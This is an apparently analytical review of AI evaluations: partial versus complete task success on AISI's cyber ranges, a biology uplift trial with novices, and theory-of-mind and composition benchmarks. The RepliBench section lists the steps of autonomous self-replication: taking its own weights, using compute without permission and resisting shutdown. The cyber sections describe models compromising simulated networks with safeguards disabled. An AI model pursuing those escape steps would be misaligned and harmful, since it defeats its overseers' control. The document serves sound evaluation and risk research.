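Newer and stronger models complete more tasks, but there is little sign that they are better at turning the same amount of partial progress into completed tasks. The matching number stays between about 2 and 3 with no clear trend. The two comparisons of Claude Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.8 gave mixed results. Without batching, Opus 4.8 completed about five more of the 108 tasks with almost the same partial score. With batching, its completion rate was 2.4 percentage points higher, but its partial score was nearly 6 points higher.

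Models with almost equal partial scores can differ in how often they complete the full task. GPT-5.5 and the batched version of Claude Opus 4.7 both had partial scores of about 49 per cent, but Opus completed 18.2 per cent of tasks and GPT-5.5 only 13 per cent. Opus also wrote about four times as much text per task, so its higher completion rate may be due partly to more effort, not just a better ability to finish.

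Other published scores may not be directly comparable, because researchers don't always use the same tasks. *RSIAgent* (2026), for example, reports results on 82 tasks from a later release of the benchmark and counts one task that failed during setup as a zero. The pairs in the table don't include Claude Opus 5 or its successors, so they can't show whether the newest models still follow the pattern.

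The gap in percentage points would be a misleading measure of progress, because it is zero both for a model that passes nothing and for one that passes everything. With a matching number of 2.5, the gap is widest, at about 33 points, when the partial score is 54 per cent, which is close to the scores of the strongest models in the table. A later model with the same matching number and a partial score of 80 per cent would complete about 57 per cent of tasks. The gap would shrink to 23 points even if the model's failures were no more concentrated in particular tasks than those of earlier models.

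## What have staged tests in cybersecurity and biology found?

The gap between partial and full success also appears in tests of dangerous abilities. In April 2026, AISI published new results from The Last Ones, its 32-step simulation of an attack on a small company's network. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished. Claude Mythos Preview, a newer Anthropic model, completed 22 on average and took over the whole network in 3 of its 10 runs, the first model to do so.

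### Steps completed and runs finished

Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of 32 steps, or 69 per cent, but finished only 30 per cent of its runs. The average is the share of runs that completed step 1, plus the share that completed step 2, and so on up to step 32. If agents complete the steps in order, the share that completed step 32 is the completion rate, which can be zero even when the average is high. An average of 22 could come from an agent that completed exactly 22 steps in every run and never finished, or from one that finished 69 per cent of its runs and failed at the first step in the rest. Only an average above 31 would guarantee that at least one run had finished.

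About four-fifths of Mythos Preview's six-step lead over Opus 4.6 in average steps came from its three complete runs. Those runs account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, so its other seven runs averaged about 18, not many more than Opus 4.6's 16. Comparing those seven runs with all of Opus 4.6's is biased against Mythos Preview, because it leaves out that model's best runs but keeps those of Opus 4.6.

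AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10. Ten runs give only a rough estimate, since six successes are consistent with a true rate from about 26 to 88 per cent, and three with a rate from about 7 to 65 per cent. If two equally able agents had ten runs each and finished nine in total, the split would be 6 to 3 or more uneven about 37 per cent of the time. The later version's results on a second range are better evidence that it had improved.

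GPT-5.5 did far better on separate tasks than on The Last Ones range. AISI's suite of narrow cyber tasks includes six that would take a human expert about 8 to 12 hours. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit. On the range, it had up to 100 million tokens and still failed seven runs in ten.

The length of the range does not easily explain this drop. AISI estimates that The Last Ones is a 20-hour task. If GPT-5.5's true success rate on 12-hour tasks were only 95 per cent, and its risk of failure per hour were constant, it would still complete a 20-hour task about 92 per cent of the time. Connecting the stages seems to have made the range harder than its length implies, although six tasks are a small sample and some of the human times are estimates.

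The security company Irregular describes the same pattern in *CyScenarioBench*, its benchmark of complete attack scenarios. Models often do well on single tasks but fail when they have to put the tasks in sequence or deal with errors they caused themselves. A test that hides these failures makes a model look more capable than it is, which is the opposite of Irregular's conclusion that tests of single tasks underestimate the risk. Tests of single tasks can still underestimate risk for other reasons, such as a small budget or a missed route.

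Even a complete run of The Last Ones covers only part of a real intrusion. AISI's ranges start after the attacker has gained access to the network. The Last Ones also has no active defenders, and the model is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. The completion rate therefore measures how often the model succeeds when it already has access and nobody responds. AISI limited its conclusion accordingly, saying that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them.

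### A stage that no run reached

AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system. The attacker has to get through office-type computer systems before it can reach the industrial equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview failed the range, but it got stuck in the office-type systems, so AISI warned against concluding that it was bad at attacking industrial ones.

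The success rate for a stage is the number of runs that passed it divided by the number that reached it. If no run reaches the industrial stage, the rate for that stage is undefined, and the model's ability there could be anything from nil to perfect. A developer who took the overall score of zero as proof of weakness at the industrial stage could be wrong, and a modest improvement at the earlier stage might then be enough to produce complete attacks.

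The later version of Mythos Preview finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 runs. Its success rate at the industrial stage in those runs was therefore between 30 per cent, if all ten reached that stage, and 100 per cent, if only the three successful runs did. We can't tell from the completion figures whether the new version had improved at the industrial stage or only at reaching it. AISI could have tested the first version on the industrial stage separately by starting it from a prepared state at the edge of the industrial equipment.

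AISI concluded from the change between versions that a developer can substantially alter a model's measured ability without releasing a new model. A stage-by-stage record for one version may therefore be out of date for the next.

### A network with no planted route

The builders of The Last Ones planted its weaknesses and arranged them in a chain. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from a harder range with stronger security and no planted route. The accompanying technical report, AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), says the purpose was to test whether models can find and exploit a path through a network whose design had passed a security review.

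The network belonged to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, and the goal was to gain administrative control of the research systems. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 completed runs, and an unrelated technical fault ended a twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

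Twelve successes in twelve runs don't prove perfect reliability, because an agent with a true success rate of 74 per cent would achieve this about 2.5 per cent of the time, but they are much stronger evidence than three successes in ten. They also surprised the test's builders. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

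A misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal systems without first taking over a machine on the outside of the network. They still had no login details, but AISI described their starting point as one of "assumed compromise". This flaw matters especially for inferring end-to-end ability from subtasks, because the models in effect started from a prepared state by accident. The runs measured how often the models could take control once they could reach the internal systems, but did not test whether they could get that far.

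AISI plans to test models on the next version of the range starting both outside and inside the network. If a model succeeded in 90 per cent of runs from inside and 45 per cent from outside, an evaluator could infer that it broke into the network in about half of the outside runs, provided that a model that breaks in is as likely to succeed from there as one that starts inside.

Other conditions of the test make the models look more dangerous than they would be against a well-defended company. AISI disabled the models' safeguards, so a member of the public using the normal product would find it harder to repeat the attack. The network's machines had automatic protection, but there was no security team, and no human or AI responded to the intrusion. AISI had also turned off one of the usual Windows security features for technical reasons.

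Other features of the test may make the AI systems look less dangerous than they are. AISI thought better scaffolds, larger budgets and human guidance could improve the results, according to Help Net Security. The small, tidy network also lacked the old and neglected systems that real companies accumulate. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* says the test network may have been more secure than many real company networks.

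Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which reviewed the range's design, said these mixed results did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. He nonetheless thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. The second claim needs much less evidence because it concerns only the weaker networks.

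#### What a milestone list could have measured

An evaluator could not have written a list of 32 steps for Zero Energy in advance, because nobody had planned a route. The network's layout suggests a few broad stages: getting past the outer machines, gaining a position inside, and taking control of the research systems. The misconfigured router would have made even this short list unreliable. Under strict grading, a run that reached the internal systems without taking over an outer machine would have failed the first milestone, and the milestone method would not have continued it. The method could therefore have given an estimate close to zero for models that reached the goal in all 23 of their completed runs.

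The list would also have left out much of what the models did. AISI observed them forming hypotheses about unfamiliar systems, designing experiments to test them, and building or repairing their own tools. It had not seen this behaviour in any of its earlier ranges. When a model invents a technique during a run, evaluators can score that technique only by its results.

Intermediate results would have been valuable for GPT-5.6 Sol, however, because its score of zero doesn't show how far it got. Evaluators could identify the points that all 23 successful runs passed and check how many of them GPT-5.6 Sol reached. They could also save the state of the network at each point and start the older model from there. If it finished easily when started from the second point or any later one, the two generations would differ mostly in one early stage. The points might not be compulsory, since a 24th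 successful run could take a different route.

A single hard ability that GPT-5.6 Sol lacked could explain the change from no successes to complete success with GPT-6 Astra. That ability may be finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in real software. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra found and exploited several such flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol had not identified. This ability probably matters more on a network with no planted weaknesses than on The Last Ones. But many small gains in reliability could produce an equally sudden change, as the earlier arithmetic for a 32-step attack showed, and the completion rates alone can't distinguish the two explanations.

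### A laboratory trial with novices

Tests in biology usually measure how much an AI system helps a person, who has to do the physical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people with almost no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI models were the leading ones available in mid-2025, with their safety filters turned off. Over eight weeks, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions and attempt five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

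The main measure was how many participants passed all three tasks in the core sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI help (5.2 per cent) and five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent) did so. After seeing the low completion rates, the researchers also fitted a statistical model that pooled results across tasks and allowed for differences in participants' skill. The table gives the main comparisons as ratios, where a value above 1 means the group with AI help did better.

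| Measure | Success with AI help relative to without | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Core sequence, raw results | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Core sequence, pooled model | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 |
| Typical task of this kind, pooled model | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

Very few novices with AI help completed the sequence in eight weeks, and the true rate for similar people under the same conditions is unlikely to be above about 13 per cent. That is far below the 40.4 per cent the researchers assumed when planning the trial and the 27 per cent that specialists and experienced forecasters predicted.

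The same rates, 5.2 against 6.6 per cent, are only weak evidence about the effect of AI and do not prove that it gave no help. The interval runs from a fourfold reduction in success to a 2.6-fold increase, so it includes the roughly twofold increase that the researchers had planned to detect. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial of this size, with so few people succeeding, would have detected a doubling of the odds only about 36 per cent of the time.

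The estimate of 1.42 suggests that help from these models probably raised a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this kind, with a probability of about 86 per cent, but an effect larger than 2.6-fold is unlikely. Pooling different tasks makes the estimate more precise, but also makes it depend on the statistical model, which the researchers chose after the trial.

The same pooled model gives an uplift of 1.32 for the whole core sequence, well below the 2.9 that results from multiplying 1.42 across its three tasks. One likely reason is that skill affects success on all three. If the same able people tend to pass every task, AI help that gets a few more people through one task may not get them through the other two. The figure of 1.42 also describes a hypothetical new task, not the average of these three. An uplift of 1.32 on the 6.6 per cent who succeeded without AI would mean about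 two more successful novices in every hundred.

#### Progress without completion

The researchers also broke four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps and recorded how many people in each group completed each one. The group with AI help was ahead at 21 of them, all but the final step of the DNA assembly task. These results are not independent, because a person can reach a later step only by passing the earlier ones, so a group in which more people start a task may stay ahead all the way through it. Hong and colleagues used a method that allows for this order and estimated a probability of between 81 and 96 per cent, depending on the task, that AI help improved progress. This is reasonable evidence of a benefit, but much weaker than a lead at 21 of 22 independent steps would be.

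Part of the benefit seems to have been that people started sooner. In the DNA assembly task, people with AI help submitted their first requests for materials earlier than those without it, but both groups requested the right materials about equally often, and the models frequently gave wrong answers. An evaluator who scored only the speed of the first request would have seen a clear advantage at a step where the AI barely improved the quality of the work.

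The clearest gain was in cell culture, where 68.8 per cent of people with AI help succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of those without it. Even this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance in the full group, but it met the threshold among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions. Cell culture was also the task on which novices without AI did much better than expected. The researchers had thought it would be hard because people usually learn it by working beside an expert. This suggests that specialists can misjudge which step in a process is the bottleneck.

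The models had looked more capable on written tests. By 2025, leading models were outperforming experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge, laboratory planning and troubleshooting, and Hong and colleagues chose the models for the trial partly because of such scores. Tests that use expert questions in technical language may overstate how useful a model is to someone who doesn't know what to ask or can't recognise a wrong answer. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a physical technique is easier to learn by watching it.

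The trial was closer to a real project than a written test is, but it didn't join the stages together. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and the virus task used ready-made DNA, so a mistake in the DNA assembly task couldn't affect it. Participants could therefore complete the "sequence" by passing each of the three tasks at some point, without carrying their own work from beginning to end. A novice attempting the whole process in the same eight weeks would probably succeed less often. A more skilled person, someone with more time, or a novice using a newer model might do better, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case.

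### Self-replication in components

Evaluators can't safely let an AI system try to copy itself across the real internet. In April 2025, AISI introduced RepliBench, a benchmark meant to detect the abilities behind self-replication as they emerge. It divides self-replication into component tasks that evaluators can test separately under controlled conditions.

To spread without human help, an AI system would have to obtain a copy of its own weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned), find computers to run the copy on, pay for them or use them without permission, and keep the copy running when someone tried to shut it down. A model's reliable failure at one of these steps rules out the complete behaviour only if the model has no way around that step, which depends on the setting. For example, a model whose weights are already public doesn't need to steal them, and a human accomplice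 could supply the money.

Even a system that succeeded at every component might not be able to connect them over days or weeks while cloud companies and security teams respond. According to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found early signs of abilities linked to autonomy, but only in tightly controlled experiments, and no model AISI tested had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour.

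That statement combines two kinds of evidence. Signs of an ability in a controlled experiment are evidence of what a model can do when an evaluator asks for it, while the absence of spontaneous behaviour is evidence of what it tends to do unprompted. Neither gives a probability that an attempt at self-replication would succeed outside the laboratory. The statement also covers models available before any had completed The Last Ones, so it is not a reliable description of the models tested on Zero Energy.

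### From benchmark scores to a risk estimate

Regulators and developers often want to know how much harm to expect, which a completion rate on a range doesn't tell them. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a way to get from test results to such an estimate. They work at SaferAI, an organisation concerned with AI risk management, and developed the method mainly for cyberattacks. Their basic calculation multiplies four quantities:

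Expected harm per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × P(an attempt succeeds) × damage per success

The third quantity depends on the steps of the attack. For each scenario, which combines a type of attacker, a target and a method, the modeller lists the tactics that the attacker needs and gives each a probability of success. Benchmark results come in at this point, in roughly the following order:

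1. Experts estimate each probability for an attacker who makes little or no use of AI.
2. The modeller chooses indicators of what an AI system can do, such as its score on a particular benchmark.
3. Experts estimate how far a system with a given score would raise each probability. They give a most likely value and a range, and revise their estimates through a structured process.
4. A computer draws values from those ranges thousands of times and calculates the total harm each time, a technique known as Monte Carlo simulation.

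The result is a distribution of possible harm, which supports claims such as "there is an X per cent chance that damage will exceed Y dollars in a year". Once experts have linked benchmark scores to probabilities, the modeller can update the estimate for a new AI system without consulting them again. The modeller can also see which step contributes most to the risk. Rodriguez and colleagues instead asked how much AI reduces the cost of the most expensive steps. Murray and colleagues prefer probabilities because they think these apply more easily to risks outside cybersecurity.

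Converting a benchmark score into a probability of completing a step is the weakest part of the inference, because it relies on judgement. A modeller who saw GPT-5.5's near-perfect success on long separate tasks, and gave every step of The Last Ones a probability close to 1, would have wrongly predicted that the model would almost always finish. Experts can also misjudge the effect of AI help. In the biology trial, forecasters expected it to more than double the completion rate, and they overestimated the rate in both groups.

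#### Where dependence enters

Suppose an attack has five steps. An attacker passes each one 50 per cent of the time without AI and 70 per cent of the time with it, an uplift of 1.4 at every step. Ten groups each make 20 attempts per year, 200 in total. The table shows the two extremes, in which the steps are either independent or all decided by one underlying factor, such as how badly the target maintains its systems.

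| | Success per attempt without AI | Success per attempt with AI | Uplift | Successful attacks per year with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent steps | 3.1% | 16.8% | 5.4 times | About 34 |
| One factor decides every step | 50% | 70% | 1.4 times | 140 |

Both rows use the same probabilities for the individual steps. If the steps are independent, the baseline risk is low and AI appears to increase it greatly, whereas if a common factor decides them, the baseline is already high and AI adds much less in relative terms. A modeller who wants to avoid assuming either extreme has to ask the experts for conditional probabilities, and can then check the model against records of real attacks. If attackers without AI succeed far more often than 3 per cent of the time, the steps can't be independent at these rates.

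The experts' uncertainty about how good the AI system is can be another source of dependence. Suppose they think the success rate at each of the five steps is equally likely to be 50 or 90 per cent. If the simulation draws the five rates separately, high and low values mostly offset each other, and the average success rate for the whole attack is 16.8 per cent. In the worst case, all five rates are 90 per cent and the attack succeeds 59 per cent of the time, but this comes up only once in 32 draws. However, the experts may have based all five estimates on the same benchmark. If that benchmark understates the system's ability, all five rates will be too low together. If the simulation instead uses a single draw to set all five rates, the average rises to 31 per cent and the worst case comes up half the time.

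Murray and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They note that attempts to quantify safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use, often assume that the supporting claims are independent. They accept that high confidence in an overall conclusion is also hard to reach with their own method, but believe that ranges and Monte Carlo simulation make it possible. This is too optimistic if it means that simulation accounts for dependence by itself. A simulation reproduces whatever relationship between the steps the modeller has built into it, and more draws only make that model's result more precise. Murray and colleagues also mention Bayesian networks, diagrams that specify how the probability of one event changes with others, which at least require the modeller to state the relationships explicitly.

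The other quantities in the calculation may also be related. An AI system that makes attacks more likely to succeed will probably also attract more attackers. Suppose there are two equally likely futures, one with 100 attempts that each succeed 3 per cent of the time, and one with 300 attempts that each succeed 17 per cent of the time. Multiplying the average number of attempts by the average success rate gives 20 successful attacks. The true average is 27, because the higher success rate occurs in the future with more attempts.

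Murray and colleagues say that no risk model can cover every scenario, so they choose a set meant to represent the rest. That set can miss scenarios, which is a larger version of the problem with listing only one route through a task. The models that solved Zero Energy found paths that AISI had not placed there, and a scenario written beforehand would have given those paths no probability. Data on actual harm could expose such omissions, but Murray and colleagues point out that there is still very little data linking harm to AI use.

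## Do abilities that are present separately get used together?

Even if an evaluator has shown that a model can plan, remember and infer what other people believe, the model may not use these abilities together. The simplest experiments on this problem use questions that require two facts.

### Two facts in one question

A model may correctly answer that Nikola Tesla died at 86 and that element 86 is radon, yet wrongly answer "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" In 2022, Ofir Press and colleagues named this shortfall the compositionality gap. It is the share of two-step questions that a model gets wrong, among those for which it answers both single-fact questions correctly. If a model gets both facts right for 80 of 100 two-step questions and answers 48 of those 80 correctly, its compositionality gap is 32 in 80, or 40 per cent.

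Larger models know more facts, but Albayaydh and colleagues note that size alone did not close the gap. Press and colleagues found that writing out the intermediate steps narrowed it. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes a stricter test, in which researchers trained models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts, so that no model could have memorised the combined answers. The models did well on two-step questions when they could write out their reasoning. When they could not, they failed to combine two invented facts but could sometimes combine an invented fact with one from their original training.

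*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation based on a small model trained from scratch on artificial facts. A language model processes text through a stack of layers. On two-step questions, the small model's lower layers worked out the intermediate answer (Tesla's age, in the example), and the upper layers then had to use it to retrieve the second fact. But when the model learned that second fact by itself, the lower layers retrieved it and the upper layers only converted the result into an output, so the upper layers had never been trained to retrieve it. The model combined facts reliably if the second one had already served as a second step in training, and failed consistently if it had not.

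Training the upper layers further on single facts, in the form that the lower layers produce, substantially improved results without any two-step examples. Running the intermediate result through the same layers a second time also worked. Written reasoning probably helps for a similar reason, because the written intermediate answer goes back in at the bottom layer. The diagnosis comes from a network of only eight layers, so it may not explain every failure in a large model.

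Newer models can combine more facts without writing out their reasoning. In January 2026, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested models on questions that combined facts they already knew, and required an immediate answer. Gemini 3 Pro got 60 per cent of two-step questions and 34 per cent of three-step questions right, compared with 31 and 7 per cent for Claude Opus 4. Progress was uneven, since Opus 4 did better than the later Opus 4.5. *Think Fast* (2026) found that, on a different task, the best models could reliably track data over five or six steps without written reasoning.

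Agents can normally reason in writing, so a failure on these questions is weak evidence that an agent couldn't combine the same facts during a long task. The failure matters more if a model has to reason without writing its steps where others can read them.

### Knowing what someone believes and using it

Psychologists use the term theory of mind for the ability to work out what others know, believe and want. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, tested whether models that can do this also use the result. Each of their 1,147 two-sentence stories contains something that a character is unlikely to know. In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model then answers three questions:

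- Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould?
- Will she pay for the chips or report the mould?
- She paid for them. Was that reasonable?

Three human annotators had to approve every aspect of a story before it entered the test. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50 per cent. The table gives the share of correct answers for five models.

| Model | What the character knows | What the character will do | Whether the action was reasonable |
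|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

GPT-4o and o1-preview were equally good at inferring what characters knew, but o1-preview was far better at predicting what they would do. A test of the component ability alone would not have shown this difference. GPT-5, which is newer than o1-preview, did worse on both applied questions, so the gap did not shrink steadily with each newer model.

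Scores far below 50 per cent suggest a consistent error rather than guessing. In one story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o reasoned step by step that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control, as if the neighbour could see inside the box.

Gu and colleagues also added the model's own answer to the first question to the prompts for the others, as a reminder. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose to 96.9 per cent on behaviour and 84.1 per cent on judgment. GPT-4o rose to 82.8 per cent on behaviour but only 42.2 per cent on judgment. The reminder adds no information about the story, but it shows the model which of its inferences is relevant. Success with the reminder doesn't show that a model would make the connection alone, although users can easily add the same reminder. Part of the gain on judgment may come from removing an ambiguity,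 because "reasonable" could refer either to what Mary knew or to whether buying mouldy food is a good idea.

In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) asked whether such failures reflect a missing capacity or one that models have but don't apply. They tested three fairly small open models on the same stories. Llama-3.1-8B correctly inferred what characters knew in 99.4 per cent of cases but correctly predicted their behaviour in only 28.9 per cent. A reminder raised its accuracy on behaviour to 63.2 per cent, and a few steps of extra training on a related solved question raised it to 69.7 per cent.

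When the researchers showed the model a solved question instead of training on it, its behaviour score rose to 66.0 per cent, but its judgment score fell from 26.2 to 14.0 per cent. Saxena and colleagues point out that an improvement doesn't prove the model already had all the necessary knowledge, and that a lack of improvement doesn't prove the model is incapable. The size of the gap also depends on the testing method. Gu and colleagues had measured the same model at 88.1 per cent on knowledge, 38.5 per cent on behaviour and 54.6 per cent on judgment.

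A model can also be given a description of a person's mental state and make little use of it. *DialToM* (2026) tests whether models can use a profile of a speaker's mental state to forecast how a conversation will go. In 50 pairs of reasoning records, Gemini 3 Pro typically checked each option against specific parts of the profile, while GPT-5 tended to identify the general theme and stop. In five of its records, GPT-5 did not engage with the profile at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scored the records, so the comparison depends on another model's judgement.

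### From prediction to action

A model that can predict what others will do may not act on its predictions. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, call the ability to predict others literal theory of mind, and the ability to adapt to them functional theory of mind. They had models play 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that made the same move every time. A win scored one point and a loss minus one. Mixtral 8x7B correctly predicted the opponent's next move 96.7 per cent of the time. Acting on those predictions would have put it only 0.05 points per round below the maximum, but it finished 0.54 points below. Llama 2 70B predicted the moves equally well but finished 0.97 points below, about the same as random play.

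These models date from 2023, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test, run on newer models in a simulated household. Several agents have to arrange objects together, but each can enter only some of the rooms, has private information and can send only a few messages. At the end of a run, the evaluators ask each agent what another agent knows, so they can compare reporting and acting on the same task. They kept only tasks that agents could complete when all of them had all the information, so trouble with moving objects is unlikely to explain most failures.

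The seven models answered 45 per cent of the belief questions correctly on average, but completed about 5 per cent of the hard tasks on single runs. By the stricter standard of success in all three runs, no model completed any hard task, and the average for the belief questions would fall to about 16 per cent.

The table gives single-run averages for the four models with complete data.

| Model | Standard: tasks completed | Standard: beliefs reported correctly | Hard: tasks completed | Hard: beliefs reported correctly |
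|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |

On the standard tasks, the gap between reporting and acting disappears on average, and both Gemini models did better at acting than at reporting. Much of the difference between the two sets probably comes from how the researchers built the hard one. An automated generator worked from example tasks, and models had failed to complete 90 per cent of the examples for the hard set, compared with 80 per cent for the standard set. Choosing failed tasks as examples lowers the completion rate but need not lower the score on belief questions. The hard set shows that models can report more than they act on in many tasks, but not how common such tasks are.

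The belief scores were a poor guide to which model would act best. On the standard tasks, o3 had the highest belief score of all seven models and the lowest completion rate of the four in the table. Across the seven models, the correlation between belief score and completion rate is about 0.6 on the standard tasks and 0.25 on the hard ones. With so few models, neither figure is clearly different from zero. The 0.6 figure may also be inflated, because the evaluators counted missing runs as failures for three models, which lowers both scores.

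Juneja and colleagues reviewed 40 failures and attributed 37 to poor coordination. In one, an agent knew which cabinet was the target and was able to message its partners, but it told them only after they had used up their messages and put the object in the wrong cabinet.

The newest models still have trouble with some kinds of social inference, even when they don't have to act on it. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) tests higher-order theory of mind, such as working out what one person thinks another believes. In September 2026, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each answered about 59 per cent of its 1,800 questions correctly when prompted to reason step by step, without extended thinking. HOPTRACE, a more structured procedure, raised both to about 71 per cent and DeepSeek-V4-Pro from 46 to 72 per cent. *Are LLMs Smarter Than Chimpanzees?* (2026) reports that most leading models performed close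 to chance on tasks such as predicting actions from what a character knows. A model that scores 98 per cent on Mary's awareness of the mould may therefore still fail at harder inferences of the same kind, and an evaluator could mistake this for a failure to combine abilities.

### Games and simulated businesses

Strategic games require a player to use several abilities together and decide when to use each. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tests a small combination of such abilities. A model has to give characters a particular belief by planning which rooms to send them to, since what they see there affects what they believe. Leading models could do this, and were more likely to succeed when the task did not involve deception. Models can thus combine planning with belief inference, at least in a simple simulated setting.

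*SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) tested ten models on 22 games, from simple payoff games to games with hidden roles, all with winners decided by the rules. Success at keeping secrets correlated more strongly with scores on theory-of-mind and privacy benchmarks than with general-knowledge scores. This is some evidence that component tests predict play, but only for one aspect of it. No model was best at every game, and the rankings changed with the type of game and the side a model played, so no single component score could predict every ranking. In Chameleon and Spyfall, players have to hint at a shared secret without revealing it to an outsider, and half of the models gave away their side's secret.

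Winning is also a noisy measure of skill, since a team can win because its opponents blunder. *Beyond Survival* (2025) therefore compares models' choices with those of human players. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) uses human-style ratings of complete games, with separate marks for reading other players, influencing them and choosing a sound strategy. The evaluators didn't know which model they were rating and were told not to give a high mark merely because the good side won. But they knew how each game ended, which could still have influenced their marks. To find out whether component skills predict results, researchers would need to score the skills in one set of games and the results in another.

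Simulated businesses also require an agent to stay consistent over a long period. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), an agent runs a vending machine. Each subtask is simple, but performance often deteriorated over long runs. According to *AutoVend* (2026), a similar later benchmark, successors have extended the simulation to a full year and added competing agents, while others simulate a supermarket or up to four online shops that share a warehouse.

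Researchers have begun to supplement the final balance with profiles of an agent's abilities and records of which actions made or lost money, because it is hard to tell from the balance alone why an agent succeeded. A profile taken from the same run can't show that an ability caused the result, because making money may also raise the ability scores. For example, an agent that earns money early can afford to keep its machine well stocked, which could improve its score for managing stock.

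### Teaching models to combine skills

Developers may be able to remove the gap by training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and training strengthens whatever produced the rewarded attempts, such as those with the right final answer.

Training a model on separate skills is often not enough for it to combine them. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained small models either on single operations, such as inserting one number into a list, or on series in which each operation starts from the result of the last. Training on single operations often improved performance on those operations but did little for the series. Training on series improved performance on them and preserved or improved performance on single operations. *OMEGA* (2025) reports a similar result for mathematics.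 After reinforcement learning on two separate skills, models often scored above 69 per cent on each, but in almost all cases they failed on problems that needed both.

He, Li and colleagues attribute the difference to errors building up over a series and to later operations starting from states that training on single operations may never have covered.

Training on combined problems can produce large gains. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins existing problems so that the model needs the answer to one to solve the next. After training that included two-part problems, a model with 4 billion parameters solved 69 per cent of three-part problems, compared with 40 per cent after ordinary reinforcement learning. For a model with 30 billion parameters, the figures were 78 and 58 per cent. The models had therefore learned something about combining problems that carried over to longer chains than those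 in their training.

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can teach models to combine skills from scratch. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, found that models can acquire new skills by composing ones they already have, such as applying one text transformation to the result of another. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model that had the separate skills improved on problems with three to five parts through reinforcement learning only if its earlier training had included solved two-part problems. The paper acknowledges that this is in tension with the findings of Yuan and colleagues. The dispute may matter little for large general-purpose models, since their training data probably contains many worked examples of combined problems.

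How far the learned skill transfers depends on how the parts fit together. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Trained models could handle more numbers and new solution structures, but remained weak on some lopsided structures. In experiments by He, Li and colleagues, models trained on series coped with differently shaped data, but their accuracy fell sharply on longer problems that split into branches and later merged. The models transferred poorly to tasks that required skills they hadn't learned.

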